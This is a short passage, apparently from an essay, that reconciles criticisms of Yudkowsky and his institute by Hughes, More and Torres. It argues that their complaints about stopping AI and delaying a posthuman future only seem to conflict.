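Other complaints only seem to conflict. Hughes said that the institute did too little to stop AI, and More now objects that Yudkowsky wants to do too much, but they made these complaints sixteen years apart, and the institute changed its policy in between. More's objection is also compatible with much of what Torres says. More thinks Yudkowsky would make people wait too long for a posthuman future, and Torres thinks nobody should be trying to bring one about. Both could be right about what Yudkowsky wants, and a conservative senator who learned of it might support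 the delay but oppose the posthuman future.
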